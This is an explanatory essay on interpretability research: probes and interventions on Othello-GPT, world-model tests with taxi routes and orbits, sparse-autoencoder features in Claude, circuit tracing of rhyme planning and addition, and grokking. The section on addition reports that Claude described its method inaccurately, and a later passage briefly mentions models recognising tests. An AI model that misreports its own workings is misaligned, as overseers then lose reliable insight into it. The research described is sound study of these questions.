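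The first version's top prediction was an illegal move 0.01% of the time, compared with 5.17% for the championship version and 93.29% for an untrained network. To test whether memorisation could explain this, Li and colleagues trained a network on 20 million games that never began with C5, one of the four possible first moves. Its error rate was still only 0.02%.

They then trained probes to tell from the network's activations whether each square was black, white or empty. Some probes were linear, like those used on AlphaZero, and added up weighted activations. Others were nonlinear probes, which are small neural networks. The table shows the share of squares each kind got wrong at its best layer.

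| Probe | Untrained network | Championship games | Random games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 26.7% | 23.6% | 20.4% |
| Nonlinear | 25.4% | 9.4% | 1.7% |

The nonlinear probes did much better on the trained networks, but a probe that is itself a neural network could be doing some of the reconstruction of the board. The poor results on the untrained network count against this, because its activations also carry some information about the moves, yet the same kind of probe could not reconstruct the board from them.

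The better evidence comes from interventions. Li and colleagues took a game in progress and adjusted the network's activations until the probe read one disc as the other colour. This changes which moves should be legal. If the altered board has eight legal moves, for example, those should be the network's eight most probable moves. Each legal move missing from the network's eight counts as an error, as does each illegal move among them. Judged against the altered board, the network's predictions averaged 2.68 errors without the intervention and 0.12 with it.

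In a further 1,000 cases, no legal game could reach the altered board. The average number of errors fell from 2.59 to 0.06. The network had not been trained on any sequence of moves leading to these boards, so it could not have stored the right answers and must have computed them from the board that its activations represented.

### "Mine" and "theirs"

The linear probes had failed because the researchers were looking for the wrong thing. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) trained linear probes to classify each disc by whether it belonged to the player about to move. Accuracy rose from about 75% to as much as 99.6%.

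If there is a black disc on C4 and it is Black's turn, the network codes the disc as "mine". After Black moves somewhere else, the network codes it as "theirs", although the disc is still black. To read "black" from this code, a probe has to reverse its answer on every other move, which a linear probe can't do. The code suits the network's task better than colours do, because it makes the rule for a legal move the same for both players.

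Nanda and colleagues could also change the board much more simply. They added a multiple of the "mine" direction for one square to the activations x:

new x = x + α · (direction for "mine" on that square)

where α sets the strength of the push. This left 0.10 errors on average, about the same as Li and colleagues' more elaborate method. Pushing in the "empty" direction erased a disc, and left 0.02. The researchers found further directions that marked which discs had just changed colour, and attention heads that looked only at one player's moves.

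So the poor results of the first linear probes, like those of some probes for pawns in AlphaZero, did not mean the network lacked the information.

High accuracy can also mislead, because a probe could get many squares right by recording who placed each disc and ignoring every later change of colour. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) therefore compared the probes with a board on which no disc ever changes colour. The linear probe for "mine" and "theirs" closed 92% of the gap between that board's accuracy and 100%. For example, if the board were correct on 88% of squares, a probe that closed 92% of the gap would be correct on about 99%, recovering 11 of the 12 missing percentage points. The linear probe was therefore reading the effects of captures as well as the list of moves.

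The finding also holds across different networks. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven kinds of language model on Othello, including versions of LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, and found that the models learned very similar features of the board. The researchers could match these features to the real board with up to 99% accuracy without using labelled examples.

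### A board built from shortcuts

*OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, a 2024 report from a research training programme, found that the network works out the board using many rules of thumb. A programmer would instead write a short procedure that goes through the game move by move and turns over the trapped discs. One of the network's rules was roughly that if a player has just moved to A4, and B4 and C4 are both occupied, then B4, C4 and D4 should shift towards "theirs". The rule is often right, but when it is wrong, the network has the wrong colours on B4 and C4 until later layers correct them.

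The network's choice of legal moves looked similar. For each square, between 15 and 18 arrangements of discs make a move there legal, for a total of 1,036. In three of the middle layers, the researchers found neurons (single units of the network) that each responded to a few of these arrangements for one square. Together these neurons covered 75% of all the arrangements almost perfectly. Other neurons responded mainly to the number of moves played, which is useful because corners are never legal in the first few moves. The researchers' best guess was that the network had only a large collection of such heuristics, though they couldn't rule out a compact procedure as well.

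Nanda and colleagues had already noticed another kind of shortcut. Late in the game, the network often identified the legal moves in an earlier layer than the one where the whole board became readable. By then most squares are full and most empty ones are legal, so simpler clues may be enough. The network's internal board still mattered, because when the researchers altered it in late positions, the average number of errors fell from 1.99 to 0.11.

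Some readers of *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* thought this didn't count against a world model. One pointed out that an ordinary program for finding legal moves also runs a long series of local checks. If a computer did all the checks at once, an observer who had never seen the program might take them for unrelated rules. Others noted that the network has eight layers and a game can last 60 moves, so it can't replay the game one move at a time. It also can't start from the finished board of the previous turn, because that board only becomes available in a late layer, after the network would need it. A set of rough rules that correct one another may be close to the best that a network built this way can do.

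Othello-GPT clearly has a world model in one respect, because it represents the state of the board and uses that representation. It computes the state with the heuristics, which are individually unreliable but together get it right almost every time. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026), a philosophical account, likewise treats the network as having learned an internal model of both the board and the rules.

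The case that Othello-GPT understands the rules is weaker. A person who grasps what it means to trap a disc can apply the idea to any square, and to a larger board, but Othello-GPT seems to have learned what trapping looks like separately for each square. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (2026) suggests that the separation is not complete, because it reports that the directions for different squares and colours share structure. But this finding concerns how the network represents the board, and the network could still have learned the trapping rule square by square. Even a complete grasp of the rules would not show that the network could learn a different game, as Wu stresses.

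### Two routes to one junction

Predicting legal moves is a weaker test than it seems. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a variant of Connect Four in which players drop discs into seven columns, each 1,000 discs high, until the board is full. A program that picks a column at random will make a legal move in over 99% of positions, because columns are rarely full.

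Their alternative comes from a classic theorem about formal languages, the Myhill–Nerode theorem. In a world with a finite number of states, two histories s₁ and s₂ lead to the same state exactly when they allow the same continuations:

s₁ followed by x is valid if and only if s₂ followed by x is valid, for every x

Vafa and colleagues applied this to directions for taxi rides in Manhattan, on a map with 4,580 junctions. Each training sequence gave a starting point and a destination, then directions such as "north" or "east", and ended with a marker for arrival. The training data did not include the map.

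Suppose two taxis have the same starting point and destination. One drives east and then north, the other north and then east, and both reach the same junction, two blocks south of the destination. Either taxi could now go "north, north" or take the detour "east, north, west, north", because the possible continuations don't depend on how the taxi reached the junction. The researchers counted a continuation as accepted if the network gave every step in it a probability above 1%. If the network gives the "east" that begins the detour a probability of 5% after the first route and 0.3% after the second, it is treating one junction as two different places. A second test checks for the opposite error by taking two different situations and measuring whether the network distinguishes the continuations that are possible in only one of them.

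The researchers trained networks on three kinds of route: shortest routes, "noisy" routes and random walks through the streets. To make the noisy routes, they randomly changed the length of each street, imitating traffic, and then found the shortest route. In the detour tests at the bottom of the table, they sometimes replaced the network's turn with a random legal one, and the network had to continue from there. The destination always remained reachable.

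| Result | Shortest | Noisy | Random walks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most probable next turn is legal | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Probe identifies the current junction | 91% | 92% | 99% |
| Same situation, same continuations | 10% | 5% | 50% |
| Finds continuations that tell situations apart | 20% | 24% | 100% |
| Valid routes with no detours | 99% | 96% | 99% |
| Detour at 1% of turns | 69% | 52% | 99% |
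| Detour at 10% of turns | 8% | 3% | 100% |
| Detour at 50% of turns | 0% | 0% | 97% |
| Detour at 75% of turns | 0% | 0% | 74% |

The network trained on shortest routes found the true shortest route 97% of the time for pairs of places it had not seen together in training. With a detour at 1% of turns, it completed only 69% of routes. Its training routes averaged about 38 turns, and roughly 68% of routes that long would contain no detour, so the network must have failed nearly every time it had to recover from one.

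Vafa and colleagues also tried to draw the map implied by the networks' directions. Their algorithm used real streets wherever it could, and added an imaginary one only when a route made no sense without it. Even for the random-walk network, the map included streets labelled north-west that ran east, and others that could exist only as flyovers. To test whether any errors would produce such a map, the researchers added random errors to correct routes at the same rate as the network made them. The resulting map was much closer to the real one, which suggests that the network's errors were not just random slips. However, the map drawn from the network's directions only summarizes those directions, and the network does not necessarily contain anything like it.

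### How much does the training data explain?

The networks trained on shortest and noisy routes had no examples of recovering from a mistake. They were also learning to predict efficient drivers, who would never take most of the turns that the streets allow. A low probability for a legal but roundabout turn may be a correct prediction about such drivers, so the continuation tests partly penalise these networks for doing what they were trained to do. This defence is weaker for the detour results, because someone who knew the streets could find a way back even if they had never made a wrong turn before.

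The random-walk network is the fairer test, and its results are much better than the strange map suggests. It handled detours at every second turn. Its 50% on the same-situation test reflects a strict standard. The researchers sampled 30 continuations for each pair of routes, and a single disagreement counted as a failure. Lowering the threshold from 1% to 0.01% raises the score to 79%, while the scores for telling situations apart stay at 97% or more. No threshold produced good scores for the other two networks.

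The same contrast appears in Othello, where Vafa and colleagues tested Li and colleagues' two networks. The one trained on random games recognised the same board reached in different ways 98% of the time, and the one trained on championship games 0% of the time. With a detour at 10% of moves, the first completed 97% of games legally and the second 5%. Random play reaches odd positions that strong players avoid, so a network trained on it can't rely on strong players' habits. But the random datasets were also far larger (20 million Othello games against roughly 112,000, and 91 million taxi routes against 2.9 million for the shortest ones), so the experiments don't show how much of the difference came from variety and how much from quantity.

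Size alone seems to matter less. The network trained on noisy routes had 1.5 billion weights, compared with 89 million for the one trained on shortest routes, but it did no better after detours.

Ordinary language models of the time also failed the same-situation test. Vafa and colleagues gave them puzzles about three people in three seats. When the clues left only one possible arrangement, GPT-4 always found it. But when two different sets of clues left the same arrangements possible, it allowed the same further statements only 21% of the time. This result is weak evidence about later models trained to check their reasoning at length.

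### A test of what a network assumes

A network might pass or fail all these tests for reasons specific to the task it was trained on. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a network would rely on the true state of the world when it learned something else. Any learner has to make assumptions to extend a few examples to new cases, and researchers call these assumptions its inductive bias. Vafa and colleagues trained a network a little further on a small invented task and examined how it extended the examples. They call this method an "inductive-bias probe", but unlike an ordinary probe, it doesn't read the network's activations.

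The simplest case is a walker on a line of five positions who starts at position 1. "Right" leads to position 2, and so does "right, left, right". Researchers can give each position a random label, 0 or 1, and train the network on some walks, each with the label of its final position. If the network learns that "right" has the label 1, it should give "right, left, right" the label 1 too. If it regularly labels the two walks differently, it isn't using the position. Repeating this with many random labellings shows whether the network generally treats walks alike when they end at the same position and differently when they don't.

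Vafa and colleagues ran this test on networks trained on Othello, with boards in place of positions. On a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect, a GPT-style network scored 0.70 for treating the same board alike and 0.62 for treating different boards differently. An untrained network of the same design scored 0.71 and 0.84, so by this measure, learning to predict Othello moves had not helped.

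The reason may be that the trained networks grouped boards by their legal moves. Two different boards can allow the same moves, and the networks were more likely to give such boards the same label. When the researchers trained one type of network further to write out the whole board, it often got discs wrong but still produced a board with exactly the right legal moves. Vafa and colleagues conclude that the networks often recover enough of the board to determine which moves are legal.

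This can be true even though the probes could read nearly every disc, because a network can represent the full board and still draw mainly on something else when it learns a new task from 100 examples. They also trained networks to answer questions that, unlike the random labels, depend on the real board, such as which player has more discs. The network that had already learned to predict Othello moves got this right 96% of the time, compared with 75% for one that started from scratch, so it had learned a good deal about the board that it could reuse.

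### Predicting planets without gravity

The best-known use of the inductive-bias probe concerns planets. In the 17th century, Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses, with the sun at one focus. This was enough to predict their positions. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with a law of gravity that also applies to many other things:

F = G · m₁ · m₂ / r²

Here F is the force between two bodies, m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them, and G is a constant. Vafa and colleagues asked whether a network that predicts orbits would learn Newton's law of gravitation.

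They simulated 10 million solar systems and trained a network with 109 million weights to predict the planets' next positions. Its predictions for new systems were almost perfect (r² above 0.9999). They then applied the inductive-bias probe, using small tasks whose answers depended on the planets' masses, velocities and positions. The network often gave similar answers for very different situations and different answers for very similar ones.

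Next they trained it further to predict the force itself. For the planets of our own solar system, they supplied the true force at 1% of the points, and the network's predictions for the rest were poor. They repeated this with thousands of simulated systems and used a program to search for the formula that best described the network's answers. In five samples of systems, the program found five different formulas. One was

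F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 · m₁))

in which distance plays no part. Another was F ∝ sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁). As a control, the researchers gave a simple learning method the true masses, velocities and positions, and the same search recovered Newton's law from its answers in all five samples.

The experiment shows that the network's force predictions followed no consistent law. The search always returns some formula, and if the predictions follow no simple law, the formula depends on which examples happened to be sampled. The five bizarre formulas are therefore not evidence that the network contained five theories of gravity.

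The network also faced a difficulty that the control did not. The force on a planet depends on the planet's mass, but a planet much lighter than its sun follows almost the same orbit whatever its mass, so the network couldn't infer the mass from the orbit. Vafa and colleagues partly compensated by giving the network the true force at two points of each test orbit. Because gravity weakens with the square of distance, a force of 8 at one distance means a force of 2 at twice that distance, whatever the masses. They also repeated the experiment with pairs of bodies of similar mass, whose orbits reveal something about the masses. The resulting formula, F ∝ m₁/exp(r), was still wrong.

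A network trained only on coordinates may have had no chance to learn physics, so Vafa and colleagues also tested three leading language models of mid-2025 that had read many explanations of Newton's law: o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model received 450 positions of a planet, with the size of the force at ten of them, and had to predict the rest. The models were told that the planet was orbiting the sun but not that the numbers were forces. Most of the predictions were poor. The test was small, with five solar systems, and it measured whether the models would recognise an unnamed quantity rather than whether they could apply a law they knew they needed.

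### Kepler's method or Newton's

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced part of the failure to the way the network received its data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and treated each interval as a separate token. The network therefore had to learn from the data which intervals were next to each other, and it only partly succeeded. When Liu and colleagues tried to read the coordinates from its representations of the tokens, r² was 0.86, and points on a circular orbit came out as four blurred clusters. Without accurate coordinates, the network can't calculate a planet's distance from the sun, which it needs to calculate the force.

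They studied this problem in a simpler setting, with a point that swings back and forth on a line. For V intervals and D training tokens, the shortfall in accuracy was about

1 − r² ≈ 0.52 · V^1.33 / D^1.15

Doubling the number of intervals therefore multiplies the shortfall by about 2.5, and doubling the data divides it by about 2.2. Adding data helped less when the datasets were already much larger. Using more numbers to represent each token hardly helped beyond a low limit, which is further evidence that a bigger network would not have solved the problem.

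Liu and colleagues then gave a network the coordinates as plain numbers. At first, small errors built up until the predicted planet fell into the sun or flew away. Adding random noise to the positions during training fixed this. The network then predicted orbits better than networks that used tokens, though it still didn't calculate them in Newton's way.

The remaining difference was how much of the past the network could see. By Newton's laws, a planet's last two positions are enough to predict the next one. If the time step Δt is short,

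next position ≈ 2 · (current position) − (previous position) + a · Δt²

where a is the acceleration that gravity causes at the current position. When Liu and colleagues limited the network to two positions, linear probes could read the force from its activations with an r² of about 0.999. When it could see 100 positions, the figure for the force was about 0.9, but the probes could read the dimensions of the ellipse at about 0.998. With a long view of the past, the network had apparently learned to fit an ellipse and continue along it, as Kepler would have.

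This is good evidence that next-token-style training on orbits doesn't prevent a network from learning about forces, but the experiment was easier than the original because the sun's pull was equally strong in every simulated system. The force therefore depended only on the planet's position, and the network never had to work out a mass. Liu and colleagues also relied on probes. They didn't change the force in the activations to see whether the planet's predicted path would change too. That kind of test made the case for Othello-GPT convincing.

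Their result also changes what the original failure means, because a network that fits ellipses has learned something real about orbits, as Kepler had. It may be judged a failure only because the researchers were looking for Newton's concept. Liu and colleagues suspect that such a network would fail in situations unlike its training data, where a force law would still hold. On the orbits they tested, however, networks that received more of an orbit's history as input predicted more accurately. Training only for accurate prediction of such orbits therefore does not favor Newton's method over Kepler's.

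## Inside Claude: features, planning and arithmetic

The researchers who studied the Othello and orbit networks knew what to look for because they had made the data or knew the rules behind it. A full-sized language model may contain millions of concepts that nobody has listed, and a probe can find only concepts that someone has labeled. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) applied a method that needs no labels to Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model that Anthropic's customers were using at the time.

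### Finding features without labels

Concepts are hard to find by looking at single neurons. Templeton and colleagues inspected 50 neurons at random, and most responded in several unrelated contexts. A common explanation, called superposition, is that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by using a combination of neurons for each concept. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* illustrates this with three neurons. The first and second firing together might mean "cat", the first and third "chair", and the second and third "bread". Each combination is a direction in the network's activations, like the direction for "mine" in Othello-GPT. Researchers call a direction a feature if it responds to one recognisable property.

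To find the features, Templeton and colleagues trained a second network, a sparse autoencoder. It receives the activations x that Claude computes for one token at its middle layer. Its first layer gives each of a very large number of features a strength f, which is zero or more. Its second layer tries to rebuild the activations by adding up the features' directions d in proportion to their strengths:

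rebuilt x = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

where b is a constant. Training reduces

loss = ‖x − rebuilt x‖² + λ · Σ fᵢ‖dᵢ‖

The first term penalises an inaccurate copy, and the second penalises the total strength of the features used. Templeton and colleagues set λ to 5. Suppose the copy is perfect except for one missing part, and a feature whose direction has length 1 points exactly along it. If the missing part has length 2, leaving it out gives a penalty of 2² = 4, while adding the feature at strength 2, which completes the copy, gives a penalty of 5 × 2 = 10, so the feature stays off. If the missing part has length 10, leaving it out gives a penalty of 10² = 100, while adding the feature at strength 7.5 gives a penalty of 2.5² + 5 × 7.5 = 43.75, so the feature turns on. The autoencoder therefore learns to describe each set of activations with a few strong features instead of many weak ones.

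The result is a short list of active features for every token. People work out what a feature represents by reading the texts that activate it most strongly. The largest autoencoder had about 34 million features, of which fewer than 300 were active on an average token. Its copies of Claude's activations missed up to 35% of the variation, and about 65% of the features were never active in a sample of ten million tokens.

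### The Golden Gate Bridge

One feature responded most strongly to the Golden Gate Bridge. Templeton and colleagues gave Claude the first sentence of Wikipedia's article on the bridge in languages including Chinese, Greek, Korean, Russian and Vietnamese, and in each language this feature was on average more active than any other. It also responded to pictures of the bridge, although the autoencoder had trained only on text.

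A feature for bridges or famous landmarks in general would pass the same tests, so the researchers checked whether this one was specific to the Golden Gate Bridge. They had a larger model, Claude 3 Opus, rate about a thousand examples by how well they matched the feature's description. Nearly all of the strongest activations occurred at references to the bridge. Weaker ones also occurred at other bridges, monuments and San Francisco landmarks.

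*Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* argues that the feature's name is misleading because most of the text that activates it has nothing to do with the bridge. Both descriptions can be correct if weak activations greatly outnumber strong ones. Templeton and colleagues reply that the strongest activations affect Claude's output most. They found it harder to measure the opposite error, where the feature is inactive on text about the bridge.

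Programming provides a stricter test because it is usually clear whether code contains an error. Another feature responded to the misspelled variable "rihgt" in three programming languages but not to the same misspelling in an English sentence. It also responded to division by zero and to impossible inputs, so it grouped together mistakes that look very different. A third feature responded to functions that add numbers. It was active on a function with the uninformative name "bar" when "bar" called another function that added, and inactive when that other function multiplied. The feature therefore depended on what the code did, not just on the words in it.

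Templeton and colleagues then fixed these features at artificial strengths and watched what Claude wrote:

| Feature | Strength | Prompt | Claude's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Golden Gate Bridge | 10 × its maximum | A question about Claude's physical form | Claude is the Golden Gate Bridge |
| Code error | 3 × its maximum | Correct code | An invented error message |
| Code error | −5 × its maximum | Code with a misspelled variable | The result that correct code would have given |
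| Addition | 5 × its maximum | A function that multiplies 1 by 2 | 3, because the function "returns their sum" |

Anthropic briefly let the public talk to Golden Gate Claude, a version with the first change. It steered conversations on any topic back to the bridge.

### Is a feature more than a correlate?

A sceptic can accept all this and still deny that the feature represents the bridge. As Beckmann and Queloz describe the objection, any system that predicts text efficiently will contain quantities that correlate with whatever the text is about. Finding one that rises and falls with mentions of the bridge therefore doesn't show that it is about the bridge in the way a person's concept is. They also cite 2025 work by Heap and colleagues in which sparse autoencoders yielded interpretable features even in networks with random weights, so an interpretable feature may reflect the text more than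 the model.

Beckmann and Queloz answer with two requirements from recent philosophy. A feature represents something if it helps cause the model's behaviour concerning that thing, and if the model's use of the feature explains why the model succeeds. They add that features can misrepresent, which any representation must be able to do. Training selects internal states for their effects, which gives the states a function, so they can be active when they shouldn't be.

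The experiments with amplified features meet the first requirement better than the second. The model's claim to be a bridge is not a success, and setting a feature to ten times its maximum puts it well outside its normal range, which Wu warns about. Swapping one feature for another and getting the correct answer to a different question would be more convincing.

The following year, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic did this with Claude 3.5 Haiku, a smaller model released in October 2024 (*On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, 2025). They built a substitute for the model in which 30 million features replaced the neurons. For a given prompt, they diagrammed which features strengthened which others on the way to the answer, then tested the diagram by changing the same features in the real model.

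Claude completed one prompt, "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", with "Austin". In the diagram, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to produce "Austin". When the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated California features found in a similar prompt about Oakland, Claude answered "Sacramento". If the California features had only made the text more Californian, Claude could just as well have answered "Los Angeles". Claude was using the state as a step in working out the capital, which meets the second requirement. The diagram also contained a shortcut directly from Dallas to Austin, so Claude did not rely on that step alone.

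### The same concept in three languages

Lindsey and colleagues also asked Claude for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. They identified 27 features that seemed to work across languages, and 20 of them were active for all three prompts. Only 10 were important enough to appear in all three simplified diagrams.

The researchers could change parts of the task separately. When they replaced the features for opposites with synonym features taken from an English prompt, Claude gave a synonym of "small" in the language of each test prompt. When they replaced the features for small size with features for heat, it gave the opposite of "hot", again in the right language. These results are hard to explain if Claude had learned only separate word associations for each language. However, the synonym features had to be about six times their normal strength, which is a milder version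 of the problem with Golden Gate Claude.

Lindsey and colleagues tested how common such sharing is by comparing the features active on paragraphs and on their translations. The overlap was greatest in the middle layers, and greater in Claude 3.5 Haiku than in a smaller model. The first and last layers were much more specific to one language. The shared features were connected more strongly to English words than to their equivalents in other languages.

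### Choosing the rhyme first

Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and Claude continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". They expected to find that Claude, which produces one token at a time, improvised until near the end of the line and then picked a word that rhymed.

The researchers found that features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before Claude had written any of the second line. The rabbit features influenced the words leading up to the rhyme by promoting comparisons such as "like a". When the researchers suppressed the rabbit features at the line break, Claude constructed the line differently so that it led to "habit". Suppressing them at a later word had no effect.

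The researchers then activated the features for "rabbit" or "green" in 25 other poems, and Claude ended its line with the chosen word in 70% of cases. One of the published examples instead ends with "a timid hare", which suggests that the rabbit feature represented the animal as well as the word.

Like Leela looking ahead in chess, Claude represents something it will do later and uses that to choose what to do now. This contradicts the idea that a next-token predictor can't plan beyond the next token. It doesn't show that next-token prediction alone produced the planning, because Claude had also gone through later stages of training. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they investigated, so either their method missed some of the planning or Claude doesn't always plan.

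### How Claude adds 36 and 59

GPT-3's test scores didn't show how it did sums. Lindsey and colleagues directly examined the mechanism Claude 3.5 Haiku uses for sums with two-digit numbers.

When Claude adds 36 and 59, two processes run in parallel. One combines a number near 36 with a number near 60 to get a total near 92. The other uses only the last digits. A feature for adding a number that ends in 6 to one that ends in 9 activates a feature for totals that end in 5. Claude answers 95, the number closest to 92 that ends in 5.

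So Claude has memorised the table for adding single digits, as many people have, but it doesn't work from right to left and carry. When the researchers asked how it had got 95, it replied that it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1 and then added the tens. They traced the features for this prompt too and found the same parallel processes as before. Lindsey and colleagues explain that Claude learned to describe addition by imitating people's explanations, and separately learned to add through whatever adjustments made its answers more accurate. Claude applied the concept correctly but described its method wrongly, which is the reverse of the potemkin result. In both cases, a model's account of a concept is poor evidence of how it uses the concept.

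The feature for adding 6 and 9 was also active in texts that contain no sums. One was a table of astronomical observations, in which a period that began at minute 6 and lasted about 39 minutes would end at minute 45. Another was a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The year of each volume is 1959 plus its number, so volume 36 appeared in 1995. When the researchers substituted the feature for adding 9 and 9, Claude's prediction for the year changed from 1995 to 1998.

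The feature is better evidence of a concept than the sum itself, because it groups very different situations that call for the same calculation, and Claude uses it to infer something the text doesn't state. But a memorised table of digits plus a rough estimate is not a general procedure for numbers of any length, and the two-digit example doesn't show how Claude would add longer ones.

### What the tracing leaves out

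Lindsey and colleagues chose these examples because the method worked on them. They estimate the method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then captured only a small fraction of the mechanism. They describe the examples as proof that such mechanisms exist, but don't guarantee that Claude uses them elsewhere.

Some of the gaps come from the method itself. The substitute network only approximates Claude, and the researchers filled in the differences with corrections they could not interpret. They also copied from the real model the pattern of which words the attention heads take information from, without explaining it. In the French version of the "small" prompt, an important step from the idea of an opposite to the idea of "large" seemed to work by changing that pattern, so the diagram could not show it. Changing features in the real model helps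 catch false explanations, but it can't reveal what the diagram leaves out.

Features are also less clear-cut than the first examples suggested. According to Astral Codex Ten, closer study found that a feature researchers had labelled "God" might respond to any vaguely religious or awe-inspiring text, or to seemingly unrelated text. Different teams that mapped the same model got different features.

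Superposition, the reason researchers use sparse autoencoders, is now in dispute too. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the research company Goodfire argued that earlier researchers had misread the evidence for it, and that most neurons in large models have one main function. A preliminary study of Qwen3-32B estimated the share at roughly 90%. In *I Can See Everything*, Zvi Mowshowitz considers the work important but partly overstated. If Cammarata is right, networks still contain concepts, and researchers may be able to find them without an autoencoder.

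### From memorised sums to a rule

Researchers can completely explain a small enough network. In the best-known example, Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained a single-layer network on modular addition (*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, 2023). In modular addition, numbers start again from zero once they reach a fixed size, much as five hours after 10 o'clock is 3 o'clock on a 12-hour clock. The network used 113 numbers, from 0 to 112, so 55 + 71 = 126 became 13.

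There are 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. Nanda and colleagues trained the network on 30% of them and tested it on the rest. It soon got every training sum right while still failing on new ones, as one would expect if it had memorised the answers. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on new sums rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed improvement "grokking", after a science-fiction word for deep understanding. According to Beckmann and Queloz, someone discovered it after going on holiday and forgetting to stop a training run.

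Nanda and colleagues worked out what the network had learned. It turns each number a into an angle,

angle of a = 2πka / 113

where k is a whole number that sets how many times the dial goes round the circle. Adding two numbers then means adding their angles, A and B. The network stores the sine and cosine of each angle and combines them using identities from school trigonometry:

cos(A + B) = cos A · cos B − sin A · sin B

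sin(A + B) = sin A · cos B + cos A · sin B

Going past 112 needs no special step, because a rotation past the top of the circle simply starts another turn. To choose an answer, the network gives every candidate c a score that is roughly the sum of

cos(2πk(a + b − c) / 113)

over several values of k. For 55 + 71, the right answer (13) gives a cosine of 1 for every k. With k = 1 alone, the neighbouring answer 14 would score 0.998, which is almost as good. But the network used five values of k: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five count equally, 13 scores 5 and 14 scores about −2, so the right answer stands out clearly.

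The researchers tested this explanation by removing parts of the network's calculation. When they removed the parts that used the five values of k, the network's accuracy fell to the level of guessing. Removing the parts for all other values slightly improved its performance. Replacing the network's scores with the formula also improved its predictions for new sums. This is much stronger evidence than a successful probe, because the formula accounts for nearly everything the network does.

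Nanda and colleagues repeated such tests during training and found that the rule had developed gradually while accuracy on new sums was still poor. Accuracy improved suddenly later, as the network lost its memorised answers. Part of the training procedure, called weight decay, constantly pushes all weights towards zero, so the network keeps only those that help reduce errors. This favours a compact rule, which can replace thousands of stored sums. Without such pressure towards simplicity, grokking did not occur.

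So a network can first memorise answers and then learn a rule that covers cases it has never seen, even though its training rewarded only correct predictions. But this network had one task and saw the same few thousand examples thousands of times. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) also describes earlier experiments in which networks trained with different settings learned different mechanisms for the same sums. The rule that Nanda and colleagues found is specific to a dial of 113 numbers, since a dial of 114 would change almost every angle.

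### Rules and shortcuts side by side

Beckmann and Queloz use these findings to distinguish three kinds of understanding, each of which builds on the one before:

- **Conceptual understanding:** the model has a feature that connects the different ways in which one thing can appear, as the Golden Gate Bridge feature does.
- **State-of-the-world understanding:** the model connects features to represent facts, such as which state Dallas is in, and may update them as things change. Othello-GPT's board is their example of updating.
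- **Principled understanding:** the model has a compact mechanism that produces many facts from one rule, as the modular addition network does.

A model can have one kind of understanding of a topic and lack the others. Beckmann and Queloz also distinguish "crystallized" understanding, which is having a rule, from "fluid" understanding, which is being able to find a new one. They think language models are weaker at fluid understanding.

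None of the three kinds replaces the shortcuts that a model has learned. Beckmann and Queloz describe a language model as a "motley mix" of mechanisms that mostly run in parallel and vary greatly in how well they work. In research they cite, one mechanism in a model handled the form of a logical argument correctly, but others that responded to the argument's content could override it. The model was less likely to accept a valid argument if its premises were absurd, such as "All apples are vegetations". Studdiford and Lupyan found a similar competition in their problems about soup and stoves.

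In a more systematic study from 2025, also cited by Beckmann and Queloz, Merullo and colleagues removed the parts of a model's weights that mattered for only a few inputs. The model largely lost its ability to recite text word for word and answer factual questions from memory, but its logical reasoning mostly survived. Memorised material and general mechanisms therefore seem to be partly separate, and a high test score could come from either.

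People rely on shortcuts too, but Beckmann and Queloz argue that people can override them and look for a few principles that explain many things. They conclude that language models have real forms of understanding, but that these deserve less trust than a person's because we can't tell from good behaviour which mechanism produced it. The evidence for the highest of their three kinds of understanding is thinner than for the other two. Their main example of it is a network that can only do modular addition, whereas Claude's addition combines a memorised table with a rough estimate.

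Finding out which mechanism is at work in each case would require a much fuller account of large models than anyone has produced. Neel Nanda, who led the work on grokking, has given up on producing one. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, he says that near-complete reverse engineering was useless for studying how models behave when they recognise a test, and that simply comparing activations on two prompts worked.

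Anthropic learned a great deal from sparse autoencoders and circuit tracing, but their output is complex and people have to work out what it means. The company has therefore looked for tools with more readable results, and its *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) presents a method that turns Claude's activations into ordinary text.

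## Colours, directions and flowers: what words teach without senses

Claude's Golden Gate Bridge feature responds to pictures as well as words, but Claude was trained on both. Many language models are trained only on text. According to an old objection, such a model can't have concepts, however well it organises its features, because its words aren't connected to anything in the world.

### The dictionary and the octopus

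The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad named this the symbol grounding problem in 1990. He imagined someone trying to learn Chinese as a first language from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary. Every entry explains characters with more characters, so the learner can look things up for ever without finding out what any of them means. Harnad proposed connecting a basic stock of symbols to things the system can pick out with its senses, and building the rest from those. Someone who can recognise horses and stripes, and is told that a zebra is a striped horse, can then recognise the first zebra they see.

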